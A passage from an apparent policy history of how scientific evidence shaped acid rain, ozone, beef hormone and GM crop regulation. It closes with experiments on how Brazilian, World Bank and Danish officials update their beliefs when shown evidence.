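The OECD project left out the communist countries, which emitted a lot of sulphur. In 1977 its stations became part of a wider network, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), with members in both blocs. National laboratories take the samples, and a Norwegian institute coordinates them. Today the stations stand away from large local sources of pollution, and the coordinators compare the laboratories' sulphur analyses every year (Tørseth, Aas and colleagues, 2012, *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*), so governments don't have to take each other's analyses on trust.

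The network needed a political sponsor and found an unlikely one in the Soviet Union. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) includes the recollections of Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet negotiator. By his account, Moscow wanted a high-level European meeting on the environment for diplomatic reasons, and Soviet experts searched earlier conference papers for a subject that Western governments would find hard to refuse. They chose acid rain, and also calculated that the European part of the Soviet Union received several times more sulphur across its western border than it sent back.

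In 1978 Norway, with Soviet support, proposed a treaty. The British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders in any significant way. Sokolovsky recalls that EMEP's first results, at the end of that year, put the British "in a corner". West Germany and France then objected that few countries cared about the problem and that it was not urgent. The shared data had answered a factual objection but had not made anyone more willing to pay.

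Secrecy nearly kept the Soviet Union out of the network it had helped to promote. EMEP's model needed emissions data for each square of a map grid, which would have revealed where Soviet industry was. Soviet specialists offered instead to report total national emissions and their own calculations of how much pollution crossed each stretch of the western border. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and concluded that they could compare the results from a Moscow modelling centre with those from the Norwegian one. The Soviet Union did the calculations for itself and its allies until 1991.

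In November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. They agreed to monitor pollution and exchange information, and left limits on emissions for later.

### West Germany changes sides

West Germany resisted limits on emissions for another two years. It reversed its position in 1982, shortly before a second Stockholm conference, and soon began pressing its neighbours to cut their emissions.

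What had changed was its view of its own forests. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich, who had run long experiments in the Solling hills, warned that sulphur was altering the soil and releasing aluminium, which threatened trees across Europe. German magazines ran pictures of dying woods. Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, writes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that these articles did more to alarm the public than the many scientific papers on which they drew. The environmental movement influenced every party, and German industry had equipment to remove sulphur from smoke. (Sokolovsky remembers the Greens attacking the government in parliament during the talks of the late 1970s. Jost says they had no federal party at that stage, so Sokolovsky has probably misdated this.)

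West Germany's change of position is hard to credit to EMEP. West German officials had seen EMEP's results for years and treated acid rain as a Scandinavian problem. They changed their position when their own country's forests seemed to be damaged, although the evidence for this was weaker than EMEP's. Grennfelt and colleagues describe the forest alarms as often exaggerated, and say that researchers struggled to show that acid deposition was the only cause, or even a cause at all.

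In June 1984 West Germany hosted a conference in Munich, where officials took an afternoon and an evening to agree on a target for cutting sulphur dioxide emissions. According to Jost, they reasoned that equipment could remove 80 to 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke, and that fitting it everywhere would cut most countries' emissions by about 30 percent. He admits that the target had a poor scientific basis.

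The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 obliged its 19 signatories to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. The Soviet Union signed readily. It was already replacing coal and oil with natural gas, and its plans for the period implied a cut of at least 43 percent in its European territory. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign.

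### Britain pays for an independent answer

Britain's sulphur came mostly from the coal-fired stations of the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), a state company. The CEGB's scientists had studied acid rain, but its chairman, Walter Marshall, realised that Scandinavian critics would distrust any CEGB findings. In March 1983 he asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to supervise a five-year study. The society would have full control, without interference from the sponsor, according to *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme* (1991).

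The CEGB and the National Coal Board paid £5 million for the Surface Waters Acidification Programme (SWAP), which the Royal Society ran with the Norwegian and Swedish academies. The academies agreed on four questions: what besides acidity determines whether fish survive in a lake, which features of the surrounding land keep its water fit for fish, how far acid deposition was damaging those features, and how much a given cut in sulphur would help.

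The programme commissioned studies of lake sediments in all three countries to test rival explanations, such as changes in land use. Some used diatoms, microscopic algae with glassy shells. Different species thrive at different levels of acidity, so the shells in each layer of mud show how acidic the lake was when the layer formed. If a lake became acidic only after industry grew, and the use of the surrounding land had not changed, air pollution is the more likely cause.

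The programme was also politically convenient. On 22 May 1984 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that the link between power stations and damage attributed to acid rain was "uncertain", and pointed to the new study, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of debates. Three days later her chief scientific adviser, Nicholson, briefed her for a private seminar. In *Presentation on Acid Deposition* (Nicholson, 1984), he expected ministers to conclude that the acidification of lakes was "fairly well understood" and that the long-term solution was to reduce emissions. He thought the forest problem was poorly understood and feared expensive "panic measures". Thatcher's answer covered forests as well as lakes, which makes it easier to defend. Still, Britain was waiting for more research on lakes even though its own adviser considered that question nearly settled, while West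 Germany was acting on forest damage, which he thought was still an open question.

The policy changed in 1986. In April a minister still told Parliament that only six of 75 sets of British acidity data gave firm evidence of a rise (Hansard, 1986). On 9 July Marshall wrote to Thatcher about acid rain. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2014) lists a letter from her to Marshall about "new evidence on acid rain" and a meeting with Norway's new prime minister. On 11 September the environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that the government would let the CEGB fit scrubbers, which wash sulphur dioxide out of smoke, at three large power stations.

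SWAP held its closing conference in March 1990, so its final results cannot explain a decision made three and a half years earlier. Its early findings may have contributed to that decision. Ridley later told Thatcher that the effects on Norwegian lakes and soils had been "a prominent consideration", and Marshall, who had funded the research, was in a good position to learn what it was finding. But Norway was also applying diplomatic pressure, and the concession was small. Another minister estimated that it would reduce the sulphur falling on Scandinavia by 1 to 2 percent by 1997, according to Hansard (1986). Britain supplied an eighth of the sulphur deposited in Norway, so a fall of that size there would correspond to a cut of 8 to 16 percent in British emissions.

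A second change is better documented, because the confidential papers survive. In June 1988 the European Community was close to agreeing on limits for large power stations, and only Britain was rejecting the sulphur targets. Ridley (1988), in *Acid Rain*, urged Thatcher to compromise. His scientific annex drew on SWAP and other research. Sulphur was falling on the most sensitive soils about twice as fast as they could tolerate in the long run, and the damage in Scotland, Wales and northern England was worse than officials had thought. About 80 percent of the sulphur landing on Britain came from British sources.

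His other arguments concerned money and diplomacy. The government was preparing to sell the electricity industry, and investors would pay less if they feared unknown pollution rules. West Germany, which was chairing the talks, was offering better terms than Britain could expect later. A Treasury official recommended accepting, mostly because of the sale. The energy minister read the same papers and doubted that a further £1 billion was worth spending. The Council of Ministers agreed that month, and Hansard (1988) records that the deal could mean scrubbers at three more stations.

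When the programme ended, the government accepted its conclusions without reservation. Hansard's *Surface water acidification* records a minister saying that in sensitive uplands, as in Scandinavia, there was "a direct link" between acid deposition, acid water and harm to wildlife. At the closing dinner, Thatcher stressed another finding, that a lake's acidity depends largely on soil chemistry and the route rainwater takes through the ground. The two findings are compatible, because the same rain does far more harm where the soil cannot neutralise it. Thatcher also teased Marshall about the £600 million cost of cleaning up a single power station.

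SWAP seems to have ended the quarrel over whose science to believe, which was Marshall's stated reason for funding it. It also gave the government a respectable reason to wait in the meantime.

### Cutting where it does most good

A uniform cut of 30 percent applies equally to a chimney upwind of a fragile lake and one upwind of the open sea. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base its next agreements on critical loads, the largest deposits of pollution that a soil or lake can absorb in the long term without damage. Each country mapped the critical loads for its own territory.

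To turn the maps into national limits, negotiators then used RAINS, a computer model built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria with members from both blocs. The model combines emissions forecasts, EMEP's source-receptor tables, the critical loads and the cost of controls in each country. It then searches for the cheapest set of cuts that brings deposits down to a chosen target everywhere.

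In the invented table above, 45 percent of B's emissions fall in B and 5 percent of A's reach it. If B's lakes need 9 units less sulphur, either B can cut 20 units of its own emissions or A can cut 180. A tonne cut in B therefore does nine times as much for B's lakes as a tonne cut in A. Considering B's lakes alone, the model would assign the first cuts to A only if removing a tonne there cost less than a ninth as much. In practice the model considers every country's lakes and soils together, and A's cuts might protect those of several neighbours. Costs do vary widely. Nicholson was given figures of £200 to £400 per tonne of sulphur dioxide at a large power station and £900 to £1,600 at a small plant.

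RAINS became the official model for the second sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994. The protocol set a different emissions ceiling for each country. By then negotiators from both blocs accepted the model and were using it to argue over targets and costs, a major change from the British doubts of 1978.

European emissions of sulphur dioxide have since fallen by at least 80 percent from their peak. Measurements at EMEP's stations confirm the decline, with sulphur in the air and rain down 70 to 90 percent since 1980. The protocols were not the only cause, since emissions in Eastern Europe hardly fell until the communist governments and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

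### Ozone: what negotiators knew and when

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone there blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

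Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the case for doing more seemed to weaken for a while as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. After that, evidence accumulated faster and the negotiations sped up.

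| Date | Evidence | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention: research and exchange of data, no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | |
| Early 1986 | International assessment of ozone science | |
| December 1986 | | Talks on limits begin |
| August to September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the hole | Montreal Protocol, 16 September: CFC consumption to fall by half by 1999 |
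| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports | |
| June 1990 | | London amendments: complete phase-out by 2000 |

The Antarctic ozone hole was a shock because no model had predicted it. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey found that October ozone levels above their station had dropped by roughly 40 percent. Scientists disagreed about the cause, and some suspected unusual winds. Negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions, although they must have had it in mind.

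The governments negotiating limits on CFCs relied on an international assessment in which about 150 scientists reviewed the evidence together, much as contributors to the International AI Safety Report now do for AI. It contained forecasts that the ozone layer would thin gradually over many decades. In April 1987 modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, ran the same proposed limits through their separate models, and got broadly similar results. Governments were therefore acting on a forecast when they agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs. No one had yet firmly linked CFCs to a measured loss of ozone.

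NASA was still flying aircraft into the hole from a base in southern Chile when ministers signed the protocol, so its measurements came too late to influence them. The measurements showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above, rose. Six months after the signing, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists who re-examined the ground and satellite records, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. The panel also found that ozone over the populated northern latitudes had already declined about 2 to 3 percent since 1969. These findings helped turn the protocol's 50 percent cut in CFCs into a ban.

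### Britain, DuPont and the price of substitutes

A British team had found the hole, yet the British government opposed deep cuts until after the protocol. With France, it defended a European position that suited chemical companies such as Britain's ICI. It changed course in 1988, after its own expert group advised that only a cut of about 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up. Thatcher, a chemist by training, took up the cause, and in March 1989 her government hosted a conference in London to press other countries to join the treaty. ICI was developing substitutes by then, so the new policy also threatened British industry less than it would have in 1986.

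The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, reversed its position more abruptly. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a critical paper from Greenpeace, quotes the letter. The Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The company later said it had acted on the panel's report and its own evaluation of the science.

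Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give a less flattering explanation, in which DuPont's interests helped shape the treaty. They argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that DuPont had promising alternatives. An international treaty would close the CFC market everywhere at once and open a more lucrative one to the few companies able to supply substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe do not dismiss the science, and they also credit the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation with shaping the treaty.

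The profit motive explains why DuPont was willing to accept an international treaty. It does less to explain why the company changed its position in March 1988, since the prospects for substitutes cannot have changed much in 20 days. The substitutes were also not profitable without regulation. DuPont (1986) had complained that neither the market nor government policy gave companies enough incentive to commercialise them. The treaty helped to create a market for substitutes, which made compliance attractive.

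### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas used the ozone case to develop his influential theory of epistemic communities. These are networks of experts who share certain values, beliefs about what causes a problem and standards for judging evidence, and who favour the same kind of policy. Haas argued that officials turn to such experts for advice when they face a technical question they don't understand. If members of the network hold posts in several governments and international bodies, those governments may arrive at similar policies. Haas identified a network of this kind among atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials at NASA, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN Environment Programme.

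Karen Litfin, another political scientist, objected that the science of 1987 was too uncertain to dictate a treaty, and that much depended on who presented it to officials and how. Lars Björkbom, a contributor to Sliggers and Kakebeeke, similarly complains that scholars of the acid rain convention have written at length about scientists and policymakers but far less about how security, trade and economics guided the parties.

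The British record on acid rain supports the critics. Nicholson was the kind of well-placed expert the theory requires. He worked in the Cabinet Office and had direct access to a prime minister who had trained as a scientist. In 1984 he told her that the long-term solution for lakes was to cut emissions, but it still took two more years and pressure from Norway to get scrubbers approved at three power stations.

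Haas's theory works better for ozone after 1987, partly because the treaty gave experts a formal role. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to reconsider the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using assessments by expert panels. Governments had the findings of the aircraft team and the Trends Panel at the first review, where they agreed to the London phase-out.

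## 1988 to 2010: hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops

The United States and the European Community (later the EU) quarrelled over beef hormones from the 1980s and over genetically modified (GM) crops from the late 1990s. Scientists on both sides could read much the same studies, and the EU itself paid for many of the GM crop studies. Neither side changed its official view of the risk. The beef dispute was partly resolved by an agreement on how much hormone-free beef Americans could sell in Europe.

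### Why Europe banned the hormones

American farmers have given cattle growth hormones since the 1950s. Treated animals grow faster on less feed, and about 90 percent of cattle on American feedlots receive the hormones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017). The U.S.-EU dispute concerned six hormones, three natural (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic.

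European suspicion began in the 1970s with a different drug, the synthetic oestrogen DES. French veal producers were reported to be using it illegally, and consumers connected it with reports of hormonal disorders in Italian adolescents. The Community restricted hormones in 1981 and by 1988 had banned all six for fattening animals. It applied the ban to imports in January 1989, and the United States responded with 100 percent tariffs on European goods worth $93 million a year.

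### Two committees and one hormone

The main international authority was the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises two UN agencies. In the late 1980s it considered a limit on intake of the three natural hormones "unnecessary", as IPCS INCHEM's *Recommendations on compounds on the agenda* shows. But in February 1999 it set acceptable daily intakes for them, according to the FAO, the UN's food agency. An acceptable daily intake is the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk.

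Two months later, a committee of European scientists concluded that oestradiol may cause cancer. European reviewers also said that nobody could define a safe threshold for any of the six hormones. If oestradiol promotes tumours only by acting as a hormone, a small enough dose should do nothing, and an intake limit makes sense. If it also damages DNA directly, even a tiny dose might add a little risk. The European scientists stressed the evidence of DNA damage. American officials replied that studies of human populations showed no added cancer risk from oestradiol.

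Another dispute was about how much of these hormones children produce themselves. Regulators judged residues in meat partly by comparing them with the body's own production. *Exposure to exogenous estrogens in food* argues that JECFA's 1988 estimates of children's production, which American regulators were still using, were probably far too high. If a child makes a tenth as much oestradiol as regulators assume, the same residue is ten times as large relative to what the child makes. Better measurements could settle a question like this.

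### The WTO's test for a ban

In 1996 the United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a government may set stricter standards than the international ones if a risk assessment supports them. A WTO panel ruled against the EU in 1997, and appeal judges upheld part of that decision in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

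The judges allowed European governments to aim for a very low level of risk and to follow, in good faith, a respected minority of scientists. But most of the studies the EU submitted found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly, and its general studies of hormones and cancer did not examine residues in meat. The EU also argued that farmers would misuse the drugs. The judges agreed that governments could consider this danger, but the EU had not assessed it.

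The EU invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a possible danger before science has proved it. The judges found that parts of the agreement reflect the principle, including an article that allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient. But they ruled that the principle did not excuse a government from assessing the risk.

In that form, the principle lets a government act without specifying how much evidence it needs or how much cost it should accept. European regulators applied it unevenly, banning the hormones but letting pig farmers use carbadox, a feed additive that damages DNA and causes cancer. The judges called this difference unjustifiable.

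One of the panel's scientific advisers, Dr Lucier, estimated that of every million women alive, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating beef from cattle treated with oestrogen as prescribed. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cases among the EU's 371 million people, but the estimate covered only women, so about half that number would be closer. The judges gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied residues in meat himself.

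Even if both governments had accepted his figure, American officials could have called one case in 110,000 negligible, and Europeans could have asked why anyone should bear an extra risk to make beef cheaper to produce. That disagreement is about how much risk to accept, so another study of residues would not resolve it.

The United States and Canada said they had assessed one synthetic hormone, melengestrol acetate, but refused to submit the studies, which they called proprietary. The judges had almost no evidence about the hormone and ruled that the EU had no risk assessment for it. The EU lost on this point partly because the countries demanding a scientific basis for its ban had withheld their own data.

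The panel had also inferred that the ban protected European beef producers, because hormones would have increased Europe's costly beef surpluses, whereas carbadox was used in pigs and there was no surplus of pork. The appeal judges rejected this inference because European farmers were under the same ban and the legislative record showed deep public anxiety about cancer and black-market drugs. Four or five member states had also allowed some of the hormones while the rest prohibited them, so a common market in beef required a single rule.

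The European Commission (1998) welcomed the ruling, noting that the judges had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions, but the United States still had a finding that the ban broke the rules.

### Seventeen studies and a quota

The EU then commissioned 17 studies of the hormones' toxicity, residues, misuse and environmental effects. Its scientific committee had given an opinion in 1999, before the results were in, and confirmed it in 2002 after reviewing the studies. In 2003 the EU made its ban on oestradiol permanent and its ban on the other five hormones provisional. American officials said the studies contained nothing new and did not amount to a risk assessment. They could also cite European scientists, including those at a 1995 conference commissioned by the EU, who had found no evidence of possible health risks from natural hormones used to promote growth.

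In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the question again. It found convincing evidence that people who eat more red meat are more likely to get certain hormone-dependent cancers, but said it was "currently unknown" whether hormone residues contributed. The United States could read this as a failure to show harm, and the EU could read it as a failure to show safety.

In 2008 the WTO's appeal judges let the EU keep its ban and the United States keep its retaliatory tariffs. The two sides made a deal in May 2009, and the EU opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes a year for beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones. In 2010, American exporters shipped about 16,500 tonnes under the quota, roughly three times what they had sold to the EU in 2008. The United States lifted its tariffs in 2011, and the EU raised the quota to 45,000 tonnes in 2012.

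The deal is useful evidence about both sides' motives. The EU would have had little reason to let in more American beef if it had wanted only to keep it out, though the quota was small enough to limit competition for European farmers, who feared cheap imports. The American government suspended its demand for an end to the ban in return for sales. When Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled most of the quota, the American government moved in December 2016 to bring back the tariffs, although the science had not changed. A later agreement reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States, according to Euromeat News.

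### Genetically modified crops

Scientists make a GM crop by altering its genes directly, for example to help maize resist an insect. American regulators applied existing laws to these crops. The Food and Drug Administration considers whether the food differs from ordinary food in ways that affect safety, and developers consult it voluntarily. Other agencies check for harm to farming and the environment.

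In the EU, a crop falls under a special law simply because it was genetically modified. The developer must get permission before selling it, scientists assess the application, and representatives of the member states then vote. Because of this political vote, a favourable scientific opinion does not settle the matter in the EU as it usually does in the United States.

From October 1998 the EU approved no new GM products for almost five years, and several member states banned varieties the EU had already approved. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO, according to the American Society of International Law's note *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*.

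The panel found that none of the national bans rested on a proper risk assessment (summarised in WTO, 2006). The EU's own scientific committees had already considered the national governments' reasons and found no reason to withdraw the approvals. The panel also found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it did not rule on whether GM products were safe.

By then the EU was funding a research programme on that question. It spent €200 million on 50 projects launched between 2001 and 2010 (European Commission, 2010). Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops, puts the total since 1985 at 131 projects and more than €300 million.

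The Commission concluded that GM organisms were "not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies". The Global Farmer Network, which supports GM crops, quotes this passage in *Twenty Five Years of EU Biotechnology Research*. The words "per se" limit the conclusion to a comparison of techniques, and an individual GM crop, like an individual conventional one, could still be harmful.

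National governments kept their bans anyway. EU law let a member state suspend an approved crop if new information raised safety concerns, and only the other governments could readily overrule it. In 2005 and 2009 the Commission asked ministers to lift national bans, and they refused both times. Many ministers answered to voters who did not want the crops, and they had little to gain from forcing a neighbour to accept them.

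In 2015 the EU changed the law so that governments could ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. More than half of them then banned it in all or part of their territory. This suggests that safety was at most part of the reason for the earlier bans, and that governments cited it because the law accepted no other reason.

### What the BSE crisis explains

In March 1996, after years of reassurance, British ministers admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. American GM soya began arriving in Europe that autumn, when consumers had just learned that official assurances about food could be badly wrong, so the crisis is a plausible cause of the resistance to GM crops. It did not cause the hormone ban, which was already in force, but it may have made the ban harder to lift. The Congressional Research Service notes that many European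 beef producers feared anything that might give shoppers another reason to avoid meat.

Distrust of American companies' data is a weaker explanation. If that were the reason, Europeans would have accepted the same finding from their own scientists, but the Commission's research did not end the national bans. After BSE, however, many Europeans had reason to distrust their own authorities too.

### Is Europe simply more cautious?

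Hormone-treated beef and GM crops are famous because Europe and the United States differed over them, so they are a poor sample for judging whether Europeans are more cautious than Americans. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to draw a better sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*.

The researchers collected 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic work, merged duplicates into 2,878 distinct environmental, health and safety risks, and picked 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, a risk scored +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. Two researchers scored each risk separately, then agreed on a common score. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 3 so doubtful judgements could count for less.

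The average was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Even for the nine risks in food and agriculture, the averages were only +0.03 and −0.11. The individual risks followed these patterns:

| Pattern, 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
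| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or other | 12 |

The researchers found no regulations for 12 of the 33 risks that were ties. They scored written rules, not enforcement, and gave trivial risks the same weight as deadly ones. Despite these limits, the study shows that a single strict European law, such as the AI Act, is weak evidence of general European caution.

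The political scientist David Vogel argues that American rules on matters such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs were usually stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that European rules have usually been stricter since, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. Some of his reasons, as given by the Scholars Strategy Network, are that Republicans turned against regulation, three environmentally minded countries (Sweden, Finland and Austria) joined the EU in 1995, and American procedures came to require more proof of harm.

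Hammitt and colleagues did find a slight move in Vogel's direction after 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06. A risk that switches from −1 to +1 moves two points, so three such switches among 100 risks would produce the whole change. Only five risks in the sample made the full reversal that Vogel describes.

Vogel replied that he was writing about important risks caused by business. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, answered that business caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, and that the same five reversals made up only 6 percent of those. They also named important risks on which the United States had been the stricter side since 1990, including tobacco, fine particles in the air and BSE itself. Its BSE measures included a ban on blood donations from people who might carry the human form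 of the disease.

Their sample is much better evidence about regulation in general than Vogel's cases are, but it is less useful for predicting which risks governments will fight over. Both camps agree that Europe has been stricter since 1990 on hormones, GM foods, chemicals and climate change.

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the place of science in politics, compares how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology. She argues that each country has its own accepted way of proving a claim in public, which she calls its civic epistemology. Americans expect rival experts to attack each other's evidence openly, and they trust the numbers that survive. The British have relied more on experienced people they trust to judge for the public, and Germans on committees in which the main institutions reach agreement. A study could therefore satisfy one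 public and leave another unconvinced, even if both were equally cautious and nobody disputed the data.

This would help explain why BSE did so much damage in Britain, where people had relied on the judgement of officials who turned out to be wrong. It does not explain why the British government still supported lifting the hormone ban, a position that led the United States to leave British goods off its tariff list in 1999. Wiener and colleagues, like Vogel, reject explanations based on fixed national cultures, because the rules change too much over time. But a country's way of judging evidence could stay the same while its rules became stricter or looser. The sample of 100 risks cannot test Jasanoff's argument, because the researchers scored what the rules required, not what had persuaded people to accept them.

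## 2015 to 2024: experiments on how officials respond to evidence

It is hard to tell from the history of fallout, acid rain or beef hormones whether evidence changed anyone's mind, because elections, money and diplomacy were changing policy at the same time. Experiments avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers give evidence to randomly chosen officials, or show two groups the same figures with different labels. Any large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from what they saw. Several teams have done this with serving politicians and civil servants.

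### Brazilian mayors learn what works

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with Brazilian municipal leaders. In the first, 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then picked one of four real studies at random and let the officials bid for its result with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The average bid was 45 out of 100 tickets, worth roughly $36. This supports one assumption behind the idea of epistemic communities, that officials want expert knowledge.

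Most participants received the result regardless of their bid, and then gave a new estimate. On average, the new estimate gave about two-thirds weight to their old estimate and one-third to the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (the usual unit for test scores) and read a study that found 0.1 would typically change their estimate to 0.3. But 28 percent did not change their estimate, and 15 percent moved theirs further from the study's result. Some of this is due to rounding, because participants could only answer in steps of 0.1.

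Officials gave larger studies more weight, though not nearly enough. One study had 38 times as many participants as another. If the two differed only in size, officials should have given the larger one 38 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it about five times as much. The experiment's main weakness is that it had no proper comparison group. The researchers did not ask officials who were not shown a result for a second estimate, and assumed that their beliefs would have stayed the same for a few minutes.

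The second experiment tested whether evidence changed policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained that such letters had raised tax payments in several trials. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. In the uninvited group, 32 percent of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session increased the use of reminders by an estimated 10 percentage points.

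The researchers compared all the mayors who were invited with all those who were not, because mayors who chose to attend may have been keener to begin with. The estimate implies a gap of about 4 percentage points between the two groups. If the 38 percent of invited mayors who attended account for all of that gap, the effect on them is about 10 points. The margin of error runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be very small. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a recommendation with no evidence behind it might have worked as well. Reminder letters are also an easy case, because they are cheap, offend few people and bring in money.

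### How far a belief should move

The Brazilian officials gave a new study about a third of the weight, but was that too much or too little? The answer depends on how sure they were beforehand and how precise the study was. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use the standard rule from probability theory, known as Bayesian updating:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (result − old belief)

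*k* = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of result)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures uncertainty. *k* gets closer to 1, and the belief should move further, as the official becomes less certain and the test more precise.

Suppose an official expects a cash grant to poor families to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1. A trial then finds a rise of 4 points, with a standard error of 2. The variances are 1 and 4, so *k* is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the official should now expect 2 + 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 2.4 points. If the trial had found no effect, the same rule would lower the estimate to 1.6.

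To see how people depart from this rule, Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 participants, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how likely various effects on enrolment were, saw invented results from two studies, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether the margins of error were wide, narrow or missing.

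The participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to the margins of error. In the study's model, the median policymaker behaved as if a result were 0.52 points better than it was and its variance 0.89 lower. In the example, the official would treat the finding of 4 points as 4.52 and its variance as 3.11. That makes *k* equal to 1 ÷ 4.11, or about 0.243, and the new belief 2 + 0.243 × 2.52, or 2.61.

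| Trial finds | Belief that should follow | Belief the experiment suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A rise of 4 points | 2.40 | 2.61 |
| No rise | 1.60 | 1.64 |

A typical official in Vivalt and Coville's study adjusts 50% too much to good news and slightly too little to bad news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these errors accumulate, so that after six studies the official would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, and would be too confident in that estimate.

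These figures are rough. Nearly half the participants' answers implied that they had moved away from the new result or overshot it, which suggests that many were confused or were using some other rule. Neglect of uncertainty was statistically significant in only one of three regression tests. Hjort and colleagues, who used real studies, looked for a bias towards good news and did not find one, so that bias may not be general. When officials judge danger, good news is presumably a test that finds nothing wrong, so the bias would lead them to give reassuring tests too much weight and alarming ones too little. Neither team studied this.

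Officials may neglect uncertainty partly because of how it is presented. In a follow-up with online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that participants took better account of a study's precision when shown its sample size than when shown the equivalent confidence interval.

### Figures that contradict a conviction

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 954 Danish councillors to study motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence so that it supports a conclusion one already prefers. The study used the dispute over whether private companies should run public services, an issue on which Danish councillors have strong feelings.

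In one experiment, the councillors saw how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. One school had 47 satisfied parents and 9 dissatisfied (84 percent satisfied), and the other had 107 and 32 (77 percent). When the schools were labelled A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors correctly chose the first as the better rated, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures for a "public" and a "private" school. A parallel experiment used road maintenance.

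With those labels, between 84 and 98 percent of the councillors most committed to one side answered correctly when the figures supported their side, but only 38 to 61 percent did when the figures went against it. Those who answered incorrectly had misread a table with one right answer, whereas the seismologists who argued over the Nevada explosions in 1959 had ambiguous data.

In another experiment, extra evidence did not reduce the councillors' bias. They compared two rehabilitation providers on one, three or five types of injury, and one provider did better on every type shown. When that was the private provider, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one comparison to 50 with five, mainly because the supporters improved. The pattern was not statistically significant when the public provider did better, so it is less safe to conclude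 that extra evidence made the bias worse.

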